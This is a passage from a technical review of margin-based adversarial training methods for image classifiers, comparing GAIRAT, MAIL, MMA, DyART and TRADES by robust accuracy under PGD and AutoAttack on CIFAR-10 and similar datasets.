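With s = 0 and K = 10, the weights before rescaling are as follows.

| Steps withstood (κ) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |

An image that withstands all ten attack steps gets about 1/22,000 of the weight of a misclassified one, so it has almost no effect on training. The main experiments, which used a ResNet-18, weighted all images equally for the first 30 of 100 epochs because the distance to a poorly trained decision boundary is not very informative.

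On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-32-10, GAIRAT reached 57.81% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 51.96% for standard adversarial training. With five restarts of 40 steps, the figures were 55.61% and 51.28%. GAIRAT's clean accuracy was 1.2 points lower. These tests used the same kind of attack as the training, and according to the paper, GAIRAT does not resist all other attacks equally well.

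### MAIL

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, object that the step count is too coarse and depends on the path of the attack. In one of their examples, PGD stopped making progress after 14 steps and had not fooled the classifier after 50. A version with momentum and better-chosen step sizes fooled it on the same image after about 14 steps. GAIRAT would have treated this image as safe. Ten-step PGD also gives the same count to every image on which it fails to fool the classifier, although a better attack would succeed on some of them.

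Their method, MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), replaces the step count with a gap between probabilities:

PM = p_y − max over j ≠ y of p_j

w = 1 / (1 + exp(γ(PM − c)))

Here p_y is the probability of the true class, c is the gap at which the weight is one half, and γ controls how abruptly the weight changes. MAIL can compute the gap on the clean image or on the perturbed one. With γ = 10 and c = 0, an image with probabilities of 0.6 for the true class and 0.4 for the most likely wrong class gets a weight of 0.12, and if the probabilities are swapped, the weight is 0.88. Like GAIRAT, MAIL weights all images equally at the start of training.

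The probability gap is continuous and doesn't depend on how PGD reached a point. But like the logit margin, it depends on the scale of the scores, so the example weights can change even when the decision boundary doesn't move.

### Tests with stronger attacks

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found that a small change to PGD removed GAIRAT's advantage. They multiplied the network's scores by a constant before computing the cross-entropy, which changes the gradient PGD follows but not the network's predictions. They retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 alone because an earlier AutoAttack result of 59% came from a network trained with additional images.

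| Training | 20 steps of PGD, reported | Scores × 10 | Five restarts, reported | Scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Multiplying the scores made the attack weaker against standard adversarial training but much stronger against GAIRAT. Based on the lowest figure in each row, GAIRAT is 2.8 points less robust than standard adversarial training. Running PGD for 200 small steps had barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so a longer attack of the same kind would not have revealed this weakness.

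Hitaj and colleagues attribute the effect to subtle gradient masking. A likely mechanism is that GAIRAT's scores lie too close together. Suppose the true class scores 1.0 and two other classes score 0.8 and 0.5. The cross-entropy gradient pushes towards those two classes in proportion to their probabilities, a ratio of only 1.35 to 1. Multiplying the scores by ten raises the ratio to 20 to 1, so the attack concentrates on the higher-scoring class. Croce and Hein found the opposite failure on a network with very large scores, where dividing the scores helped.

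Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, but they expected it to break GAIRAT too. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues ran AutoAttack on both weighting methods and on MMA in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022), at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. They trained each network three times and stopped each run at the epoch with the best accuracy under PGD.

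| Dataset and network | Standard | GAIRAT | MAIL | MMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.0% | 37.7% | 39.6% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 51.9% | 41.8% | 43.3% | 43.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.6% | 37.6% | 41.2% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 23.7% | 19.8% | 16.7% | 18.4% |

Standard adversarial training wins every comparison, by between 4 and 11 points. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so its figures are lower throughout.

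Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, found the same reversal for MAIL on a WideResNet-34-10. MAIL beat standard adversarial training under 100 steps of PGD (54.53% to 52.30%) but did worse under AutoAttack (45.07% to 50.31%). They tested MAIL at its final epoch and standard adversarial training at its best checkpoint. This favours standard adversarial training, but it can't explain why the order changed with the attack.

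MAIL reduces robustness less when it weights TRADES than when it weights standard adversarial training. In Liu and Chan's tests, the weighted version scored 51.97% under AutoAttack, compared with 52.19% for plain TRADES. Xu and colleagues measured a larger gap on a WideResNet-28-10, 50.14% against 54.28%. They set γ to 1 for this version, and because the probability gap lies between −1 and 1, one image can count at most about seven times as much as another. This weighting is far milder than GAIRAT's, which may be one reason for the smaller drop in robustness.

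### Small logit margins

Kanai and colleagues examined the logit margins of perturbed training images to find the cause. After standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the histogram of logit margins has two peaks, one close to zero for hard images and one further out for easy images. After training with GAIRAT, MAIL or MMA, it has a single sharp peak close to zero. Weighting lowered the logit margins of the easy images, which received too little weight, without raising those of the hard images.

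A small logit margin doesn't prove that the margin is small, so Kanai and colleagues also took the steepness of the scores into account. They counted an image as potentially misclassified if

logit margin < ε · (‖∇f_y‖₁ + largest ‖∇f_k‖₁ of any class k)

where the gradients are with respect to the pixels. This is a more cautious version of the first-order distance formula, and rescaling the scores doesn't affect it. Most of the weighting methods had more such images than standard adversarial training did, and methods with more of them on the test set did worse under AutoAttack. This makes it more likely that the boundary really is closer to the images, and that the low scores aren't just a matter of scale.

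Their analysis also suggests why larger weights have so little effect. In a simplified problem where training changes the scores directly, cross-entropy with weight w makes the logit margin grow roughly like log(wt) after a long training time t. Giving an image ten times the weight therefore adds about 2.3 (log 10) to its logit margin but does not make the margin grow any faster. The one-vs-the-rest loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, makes the margin grow roughly like 2 log(wt). In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, its logit margins were 1.87 times those of cross-entropy by the last epoch.

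Kanai and colleagues' method, SOVR, uses this loss only for the images in each batch with the smallest logit margins and keeps ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 49.4% with a ResNet-18 and 53.1% with a WideResNet-34-10, which is 1.4 and 1.2 points higher than standard adversarial training. Robust accuracy was highest when the new loss was applied to 40% of the images. Applying it to more images kept raising the logit margins of training images but widened the gap between training and test accuracy.

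Treating hard images specially can help if the easy ones keep their full weight, but the gain is small. TRADES, which does not single out any images, came within 0.6 points of SOVR on both CIFAR-10 networks. EWAT, which gives more weight to images with uncertain predictions, was within half a point of standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 2 points better on SVHN. So weighting does not always reduce robustness, but GAIRAT and MAIL consistently reduce it.

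Liu and Chan tried to improve MAIL by penalising scores that change steeply with the input, which increases the first-order distance for a given logit margin. The penalty raised MAIL's accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.07% to 46.25%, but it raised the accuracy of standard adversarial training more, from 50.31% to 52.20%. Steep scores therefore do not account for most of the gap between MAIL and standard adversarial training.

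### How DyART works

GAIRAT and MAIL rely on stand-ins for the margin. DyART (dynamics-aware robust training), which Xu and colleagues developed in response to the shrinking margins they had observed in standard adversarial training, works with an estimate of the distance itself. Its loss is

L = average clean cross-entropy + (λ/n) · Σ h(R)

h(R) = exp(−αR)/α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise

where n is the number of images in the batch, R is an estimate of an image's margin, and the sum covers correctly classified images. The threshold r₀ plays the same role as MMA's d_max. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues set α = 3, r₀ = 16/255 and λ = 1000.

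The exponential determines which images training favours when their margins conflict. Differentiating h shows that a small increase in a margin R lowers the loss in proportion to exp(−αR), so an increase counts most where the margin is close to zero. For example, one image may have a margin near zero and another a margin just below 16/255. A training step that lengthens the larger margin by 1/255 then lowers the loss only if it shortens the smaller one by less than exp(−16α/255)/255. Without the exponential weighting, this limit would be 1/255. With a large α, it would be close to zero, and the optimiser could hardly ever lengthen the larger margin at the expense of the smaller one.

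At the published setting, this protection is weak. Margins are at most 16/255, or about 0.06, so with α = 3 the smallest weight is exp(−0.19), or 0.83. An image on the boundary therefore counts only 1.2 times as much as one at the 16/255 threshold. Even with α = 8, it counts only 1.65 times as much.

DyART measures distances to a soft decision boundary, where

Φ(x) = f_y(x) − (1/β) · log Σ over j ≠ y of exp(β f_j(x))

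is zero. With β = 1, this is the boundary that MMA uses. Larger values of β bring it closer to the real one. For ten classes, the true class can lead by up to 2.2 on MMA's boundary but by at most 0.44 with β = 5, the value that Xu and colleagues chose. As in MMA, the distance to this boundary is a lower bound on the margin.

The soft boundary also saves time. FAB, which DyART uses to find boundary points, normally makes a linear approximation to the boundary with each of the other classes, so each iteration takes longer as the number of classes grows. Φ combines all the other classes in one function, so FAB needs only one approximation per iteration.

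Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the cross-entropy on all the clean images in the batch.
2. For every image with a positive Φ, run 20 iterations of FAB to find a nearby point on the soft boundary.
3. Discard points of poor quality. Φ must be within 0.1 of zero, and more than 90% of the pixels that have changed by the maximum amount must have moved in the direction that lowers Φ.
4. For each remaining point with a distance below r₀, compute the gradient of Φ with respect to the weights. Multiply it by exp(−αR) and divide it by the slope of Φ at that point.
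5. Update the weights so as to raise Φ at these points and lower the clean loss.

This gradient differs from MMA's because it is divided by the slope. About 95% of the boundary points pass the checks in step 3. A point that is truly nearest in the l-infinity norm must also meet a stricter condition, that pixels changed by less than the maximum no longer affect Φ. Xu and colleagues dropped this condition because only a very long search can satisfy it. The gradient formula assumes at least a locally nearest point, so DyART follows the margin gradient only approximately.

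DyART has no margin term for misclassified images, so it needs a network that already classifies many images correctly. Xu and colleagues therefore begin with ten epochs of ordinary training, called a burn-in period. A learning rate of 0.1 worked well in this period. With a rate of 0.001, clean accuracy sometimes fell very low once DyART began, and training failed.

### Conflicts between margins under DyART

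Xu and colleagues separately applied one step of DyART and one step of standard adversarial training to the same network, using the same batch. In an ordinarily trained network, 29.2% of the margins below 4/255 were shrinking under standard adversarial training and 15.3% under DyART. Over full training runs, the share of vulnerable images whose margins were shrinking was consistently lower for DyART. It fell over time for both methods but never reached zero.

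DyART clearly reduces these conflicts, but the comparison does not show that the exponential loss is responsible. DyART also computes its gradient at the boundary instead of beyond it, and that alone could account for much of the improvement.

### DyART's results

Xu and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack at several l-infinity radii. All the networks used weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training. The MMA network had a hinge threshold of 32/255.

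| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 64.64% | 38.16% | 7.55% |
| DyART, α = 3 | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |
| DyART, α = 0 | 85.10% | 71.67% | 54.78% | 21.55% |
| DyART, α = 8 | 86.36% | 72.29% | 53.93% | 20.08% |

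DyART is the first margin-based method in this report to match or beat standard adversarial training under AutoAttack in the l-infinity norm on CIFAR-10. With α = 3, its robust accuracy is 1.5 points higher at 8/255 and 4.7 points higher at 16/255, and its clean accuracy is almost the same. The standard deviations over repeated runs are about 0.2 points, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. TRADES is within half a point of DyART at 8/255 and slightly more robust at 16/255, but its clean accuracy is 2.6 points lower.

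Under AutoAttack, with both methods trained on the same architecture, MMA is less robust than standard adversarial training at every radius, including 16/255. In the original experiments, MMA was ahead at 16/255, and that lead was the main argument for a large threshold.

With α = 0, DyART counts every margin below the threshold equally, as MMA does, yet its robust accuracy at 8/255 is as high as with α = 3. Prioritizing small margins therefore can't explain DyART's 10.7-point lead over MMA. Raising α to 8 improves clean accuracy and robustness at 4/255 but lowers robustness at 8/255 and 16/255, as would be expected if the smallest margins grow while those near 8/255 shrink.

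The threshold r₀ also shifts the balance. With r₀ = 20/255 and α = 0, DyART had a clean accuracy of 82.23% and a robust accuracy of 54.82% at 8/255 and 24.80% at 16/255. TRADES had about the same clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was half a point lower at 8/255 and 3.2 points lower at 16/255.

In a second set of CIFAR-10 networks, Xu and colleagues replaced batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using statistics of the whole batch, with a version that treats each image separately. DyART scored 50.03% at 8/255, compared with 46.27% for standard adversarial training and 38.61% for MMA. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more varied images and 200 classes, DyART scored 18.02%, compared with 16.46% for standard adversarial training, and also had higher clean accuracy. With ten million generated training images, DyART scored 63.89% on CIFAR-10 with a clean accuracy of 93.69%, but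 Xu and colleagues tested no other method in this experiment.

DyART is slower to train than standard adversarial training with ten-step PGD. On a ResNet-18, one training step took 1,171 milliseconds with DyART, compared with 531 for the standard method. Nearly all the extra time goes into searching for boundary points.

### Elsayed and colleagues' large-margin loss

If the exponential loss isn't the reason for DyART's results, some other component must be. Brooks and colleagues tried to find out which by starting from the simpler loss of Elsayed and colleagues and adding DyART's components to it. That loss is

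max{0, γ − d}

where d is the first-order estimate of the distance to a rival class and γ is the margin that training aims for. Elsayed and colleagues compute it for each rival class and take either the sum or the maximum. They can also apply it to distances in the hidden layers of the network. Brooks and colleagues used only distances between inputs and only the highest-scoring rival.

The estimate d is the logit margin divided by its slope. Differentiating the slope with respect to the weights would require second derivatives, which take too much computation, so Elsayed and colleagues treat it as a constant in the training step. This can send training in the wrong direction. In the earlier linear example, w = (3, 4), the score at (2, 1) is 10 and the distance is 10/5 = 2. Treating the slope, 5, as constant gives the gradient (2, 1)/5 = (0.4, 0.2), while the true gradient is (0.16, −0.12).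 The difference, (0.24, 0.32), is twice as long as the true gradient and points along w, so moving w in that direction enlarges the scores without moving the boundary.

DyART avoids the problem by computing its gradient at the boundary point. The neglected term is proportional to the score, which is zero there, so no second derivatives are needed.

### Adding DyART's components one at a time

Brooks and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks, an older and simpler design than a WideResNet, on CIFAR-10. They tested the networks at 8/255 using APGD with cross-entropy, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, and then using the full AutoAttack. For each variant, the table shows the network with the highest accuracy under APGD.

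| Training | APGD | AutoAttack | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 89.24% |
| Large-margin loss | 14.29% | 0% | 87.35% |
| With burn-in | 27.64% | 0% | 86.44% |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, λ = 25 | 26.78% | 0% | 85.15% |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, λ = 1000 | 49.26% | 0.13% | 83.60% |
| With FAB | 5.40% | 0% | 85.24% |
| With FAB and soft boundary | 25.70% | 0% | 85.26% |
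| DyART | 33.52% | 33.24% | 72.81% |

In the AutoAttack column, every variant except DyART has accuracy at or near zero, so none of those variants is robust at this radius. This contradicts the conclusion Brooks and colleagues draw from the APGD column, that a burn-in period and an exponential loss improve robustness. These components changed how often APGD failed to find adversarial examples that exist, without changing how many images lay more than 8/255 from the boundary. Selecting networks by their accuracy under APGD adds to the problem, because it favours those on which APGD fails this way most often.

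The network with 49.26% accuracy under APGD but 0.13% under AutoAttack may have very large scores. Its loss treats the slope as a constant, so training can lower the loss by enlarging the scores, and this incentive is 40 times stronger at λ = 1000 than at λ = 25. Very large scores cause APGD with cross-entropy to fail, but not AutoAttack's targeted APGD. Brooks and colleagues did not test this explanation, but rerunning APGD with the scores divided by a large constant would test it.

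The evidence for the exponential loss is weak even under APGD. At λ = 25, adding it lowered accuracy slightly, from 27.64% to 26.78%. Accuracy jumped to 49.26% when λ rose to 1000, but Brooks and colleagues tried no value above 25 with the original hinge. Lengthening one margin by 1/255 lowers that image's term in the loss by nearly 4 with λ = 1000, but by only 0.1 with λ = 25, which the clean loss can easily outweigh. The weight on the margin term is therefore a more likely cause of the jump than the shape of the loss, especially since DyART did equally well with α = 0 in Xu and colleagues' tests.

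More accurate distances from FAB did not help on their own, but they may still be necessary in combination with a correct gradient.

Brooks and colleagues attribute DyART's 33.24% to its more accurate margin gradient. The linear example supports this, because a loss that rewards larger scores can fall without any margin growing. But they did not isolate the effect, since no variant had all of DyART's other components without the gradient. DyART differs from the variant with FAB and a soft boundary in its burn-in, exponential loss and value of λ, as well as its gradient.

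Using the correct gradient also did not guarantee robustness. Brooks and colleagues report a second DyART network, trained with different settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, and chosen for its clean accuracy of 84.89%. Its accuracy was 18.77% under APGD and 0.01% under AutoAttack.

Without a VGG-16 trained by standard adversarial training for comparison, it is hard to say whether 33.24% is a good result. Xu and colleagues got 54.69% with DyART, but they used a much stronger architecture and weight averaging. The smaller network or poor settings could explain the 21-point difference. Brooks and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size in a short trial, then retrained with the ten best combinations for 200 epochs using the DyART loss. But they took α, r₀, λ and β unchanged from the WideResNet experiments.

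## Comparing margin methods with well-tuned standard adversarial training

A comparison can show that one training method is better than another only if everything else is the same, including the network, the data, the training schedule, the rule for choosing a checkpoint and the attack. Clean accuracy should be similar too, because most methods can trade some of it for robustness. Few of the comparisons in the earlier sections meet all these conditions, and ordinary training settings can change robust accuracy by more than most of the gains claimed for margin methods.

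### Early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy throughout training. Robust accuracy against ten-step PGD at 8/255 reached 56.8% shortly after the first learning rate cut, at epoch 100. It had fallen to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on perturbed training images kept decreasing. Keeping the earlier checkpoint therefore improved robust accuracy by 8.2 points.

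The 56.6% robust accuracy reported for TRADES came partly from early stopping, which had drawn little notice. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4%. Standard adversarial training with early stopping matched TRADES, and they argue that early stopping alone matches the gains of nearly all the newer algorithms of the time. They also tried weight penalties, data augmentation and smoother learning-rate schedules, but only training with additional unlabelled images did better than early stopping, and only at certain epochs.

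Rice and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test set, which slightly favours checkpoints that score well by chance. A separate validation set would avoid this. But the gain remains under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, where their released network scores 53.42%, compared with 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

### Weight decay and other settings

Weight decay shrinks a network's weights slightly at every update. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that published methods variously set it to 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005 on CIFAR-10. They then varied this and other settings of standard adversarial training one at a time, always keeping the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD. The table compares some of their results at 8/255 with the effect of early stopping.

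| Change | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint to best checkpoint | PGD | 48.6% | 56.8% |
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 | PGD | 49.45% | 56.60% |
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 | AutoAttack | 46.43% | 52.19% |
| Images per update from 512 to 128 | PGD | 50.17% | 56.60% |
| Optimiser from Adam to SGD | AutoAttack | 44.04% | 48.51% |
| ResNet-18 to WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 48.51% | 52.19% |

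The weight decay and batch size results are for a WideResNet-34-10, and the optimiser results are for a ResNet-18. SGD and Adam are two common rules for updating the weights.

Changing the weight decay moved robust accuracy by 7.15 points under PGD and 5.76 under AutoAttack, but clean accuracy by only 0.2 points, so someone tuning the network for clean accuracy would not have noticed the effect on robustness. Larger weight decay helps partly by delaying robust overfitting, but it still gave better robustness when Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate before the networks with smaller weight decay began to overfit.

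They also plotted slices through the decision boundary around example images and found larger margins with a weight decay of 0.0005. Weight decay, an ordinary training setting, can therefore enlarge margins without a search for boundary points, though a few plots don't show the average increase.

Some training settings have little effect on robustness. Raising the training radius gradually over the first 10 to 20 epochs changed a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack by less than 0.4 points. PGDLS had a much larger effect at a radius of 24/255, where training at a fixed radius failed altogether.

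### How large the gains of margin methods are

The claimed gains look modest compared with these effects. MMA-32 led PGD-8 by 6.6 points at 16/255 in its original tests, and GAIRAT led standard adversarial training by 5.9 points under PGD. DyART's lead under AutoAttack was 1.5 points at 8/255. Carelessly chosen weight decay for the baseline could produce a lead of any of these sizes.

The training settings may also have hurt MMA's results. Pang and colleagues list it with a weight decay of 0.0002 and no early stopping, although Ding and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the largest average margin. It's hard to say how much MMA would gain from better settings, because the effect varies between methods. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved AutoAttack results by 3.5 points for standard adversarial training, 2 to 3 points for TRADES and about 1 point for a fast method with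 single-step attacks.

However, poor settings are unlikely to explain all of MMA's deficit. In the later CIFAR-10 tests by Kanai and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, MMA was 9 to 11 points behind standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. No single setting made that much difference in Pang and colleagues' AutoAttack tests. The standard networks in the Kanai and Xu comparisons were also well trained, scoring 51.9% and 53.2% on the larger architectures, close to Pang and colleagues' 52.19%.

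The same figures make DyART's lead more credible, since it beat a good baseline. But the lead is only 1.5 points, so unequal tuning could still explain it. In an independent comparison, both methods would need the same amount of tuning.

Pang and colleagues also ran a more controlled test of training close to the boundary. They used standard adversarial training but stopped each PGD attack soon after it fooled the classifier, as friendly adversarial training does. With the ResNet-18 and all other settings unchanged, clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to between 85.7% and 86.6%. Accuracy under PGD fell by less than one percentage point, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.51% to between 46.0% and 46.6%. This method doesn't estimate margins, so the result doesn't transfer directly to MMA or IMA. But as with MMA at a low threshold, training on smaller perturbations improved clean accuracy,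 and weak attacks showed only part of the loss of robustness.

### Average margin and robust accuracy at one radius

Even in a perfectly controlled comparison, which classifier is more robust can depend on the measure used. Suppose one classifier has a margin of 6/255 on every input. A second has a margin of 12/255 on half the inputs and misclassifies the other half, which therefore have a margin of zero. Both have a mean margin of 6/255, but the first has a robust accuracy of 100% at a radius of 4/255 and 0% at 8/255, while the second has 50% at both.

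If the attacker's radius is known, robust accuracy at that radius is the right measure.

If the radius is unknown, the choice depends on which radii are likely. Suppose it is equally likely to be anything between 0 and R. An input with margin d then withstands the attack with probability d/R, or with certainty if d is larger than R. Averaging over all inputs gives

expected accuracy = average of min(d, R) / R

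With R = 12/255, both classifiers in the example score 50%. If R is MMA's hinge threshold, raising this average is the same as reducing the total amount by which margins fall short of it. MMA's margin objective therefore suits a defender who knows only an upper limit on the attacker's strength and considers every radius below that limit equally likely.

Weaker attacks may be more likely than strong ones. If the attack radius is 4/255 three times out of four and 8/255 otherwise, the first classifier has an expected accuracy of 75% and the second 50%. It then makes sense to give small margins more weight, as DyART's exponential loss does. If most inputs are not attacked, clean accuracy matters most.

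Such disagreements also occur in real networks. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) compare methods at two radii on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-34-10 and no generated images. They measure all robust accuracies with AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.62% | 78.58% | 55.27% |
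| With ADR | 86.11% | 79.90% | 55.26% |
| With DRA | 89.18% | 83.55% | 57.71% |

DRA, which Huang and colleagues introduce, trains the classifier to form internal features similar to those of a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. ADR is a method for reducing robust overfitting. It doesn't improve accuracy at 8/255, but it raises accuracy by more than a point on clean images and at 2/255. RobustBench's l-infinity ranking of CIFAR-10 models uses only accuracy at 8/255, so an improvement like ADR's would not raise a model's position.

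### MMA at several radii under AutoAttack

This distinction matters for MMA because Ding and colleagues based their case on the average over many radii. But in the AutoAttack tests by Xu and colleagues, MMA trailed standard adversarial training at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

MMA is meant to increase the mean margin, but its mean margin under AutoAttack, estimated from these results, is the lowest of the four methods. Interpolating linearly between the measured accuracies and counting margins only up to 16/255 gives about 7.4/255 for MMA, 8.4/255 for standard adversarial training, 8.6/255 for TRADES and 8.7/255 for DyART.

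Larger margins are unlikely to reverse this order. Only 13.78% of test images withstood attacks of size 16/255 on the MMA network. To make up the difference, those images would need margins averaging about 23/255, while no image on the standard network had a margin above 16/255.

Xu and colleagues trained their own MMA network with a single threshold of 32/255, so they tested the method rather than the original checkpoints. They also left out standard adversarial training with a larger radius, such as PGD-16 or PGDLS-16, whose results had been closest to MMA's over many radii. Including these models could not have improved MMA's rank.

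### The excessive-margin argument

Margin methods assume that larger margins are desirable, at least up to some threshold. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that standard adversarial training already makes margins unnecessarily large along certain adversarial directions, which lowers clean accuracy.

For example, suppose an attack moves a picture of a cat towards the dog class. To withstand perturbations of size 8/255, the classifier only has to keep the boundary just beyond 8/255 in that direction. If training pushes the boundary out to 20/255, the extra region may contain real pictures of dogs, which the classifier will now classify as cats.

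Their remedy, *Helper-Based Adversarial Training* (HAT), adds wrongly labelled examples to limit the margin. As *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes it, HAT extends TRADES as follows:

1. Run PGD to find a perturbation δ within the usual radius.
2. Create a helper example, x + 2δ, by doubling the perturbation.
3. Give the helper a label with the aid of a network trained only on clean images, which adversarial perturbations easily fool.
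4. Train the classifier to keep its prediction stable at x + δ and to predict the helper's label at x + 2δ.

If δ has size 8/255, the two requirements place the boundary between 8/255 and 16/255 along that direction. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report notably higher clean accuracy without a loss of robustness.

*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) similarly argues that as the training radius grows, more of the perturbed training images cross into areas occupied by natural images of other classes, so the classifier has to fit conflicting labels there. This happens most to images that start near the boundary, which are the ones MMA perturbs least.

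Human judgements provide separate evidence that some margins should be small. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, collected the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the perturbed versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence. 727 images were invalid, meaning they no longer showed a recognisable object of the original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the human judges chose the same wrong class.

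If a perturbation of 8/255 turns an image of a cat into one of a dog, a classifier that still predicts "cat" is wrong, and the right margin for that image is below 8/255. This would apply to about 7% of the test set, but the estimate is rough because the panel was small and some of these low-resolution images may have been hard to recognise even before the attack. A hinge threshold of 32/255 lets MMA aim for margins four times as large as perturbations that already change what people see in some images.

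The simplest defense of margin methods is that MMA's hinge threshold can be lowered. Standard adversarial training has no such threshold and keeps lowering the loss at the edge of its radius even after the boundary has moved beyond that radius. This defense only partly succeeds, because with a threshold of 12/255, MMA gained about 3 points in clean accuracy over PGD-8 but lost about 3 points in robust accuracy at 8/255, even before any targeted attack.

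Which margins are too large also matters, because an average can rise when training enlarges margins that are close to zero. A well-tuned WideResNet-34-10 still fails on almost half of the test images at 8/255. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, argue that ordinary training trades a smaller average margin for a larger minimum one. They added a loss term that rewards a larger average margin and found that it improved robustness. The average margin therefore seems too small in networks without adversarial training.

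Finally, larger margins don't always reduce clean accuracy. DyART was more robust than standard adversarial training at almost the same clean accuracy, and DRA improved both robustness and clean accuracy by several points. HAT can itself count as margin control, because it trains the boundary to stay within a chosen range of distances. The excessive-margin argument is therefore a good reason to avoid very large thresholds, but it doesn't justify ignoring margins during training.

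### The strongest CIFAR-10 models

The highest AutoAttack result for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 appears to be 75.28%, from the top model in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of RobustBench from July 2026. The table compares this model with other leading ones.

| Model | Training loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | TRADES | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ViT-L/2 | TRADES | 95.76% | 74.97% |
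| WideResNet-94-16 | TRADES | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ViT-B/2 with DRA | TRADES and feature alignment | 95.13% | 72.03% |

All four of these models use TRADES with one fixed radius, rather than maximising margins directly, and train on large numbers of images from diffusion models or similar generators.

The plain WideResNet-94-16 is Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. They trained it on 500 million samples, with one real image for every seven generated ones. To decide how to divide their computing power between the network and the data, they first measured how robustness depends on network size and on the amount and quality of the data. A smaller network trained in this way, with 79 million weights, beat the previous best WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million, by about a point. They project that robust accuracy will level off at around 90% even with unlimited computing power, close to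 the 90.46% they estimate for people on the same perturbed images.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the result from 73.71% to 75.28% without further training. Before each activation function, it replaces values close to a feature's average with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. This also makes the gradient zero for those values, which can hinder every attack in AutoAttack except Square Attack. The additional 1.57 points are therefore less certain than the original 73.71%.

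The ViT-L/2 is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained it for 10,000 epochs and used the last checkpoint, without early stopping. This fits an earlier finding in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) that the best checkpoint came at the end of training with 20 million generated images, whereas robust accuracy peaked before epoch 90 of 400 without them. Early stopping is therefore essential for a fair comparison on the original 50,000 training images but matters much less with this much data.

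Robust models still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks. Bunzel compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found an average gap of 7.59 points. Additional data has narrowed this gap and improved robustness. Pang and colleagues' WideResNet-34-10 had a clean accuracy of 86.07% and a robust accuracy of 52.19%, both far below the figures for the leading models.

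The success of TRADES on the leaderboard doesn't show that it would beat a margin method trained on the same scale. The nearest evidence is the DyART network trained with ten million generated images, which reached 63.89% under AutoAttack and 93.69% on clean images. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES scored 63.35% with one million generated images and 67.31% with 20 million, with clean accuracies of 91.12% and 92.44%. DyART had better clean accuracy than either TRADES network but was 3.4 points less robust than the one trained with twice as many generated images. Because the amount of data and the length of training differ, these figures can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the rest of the training setup, as training both methods on the same 20 million images would.
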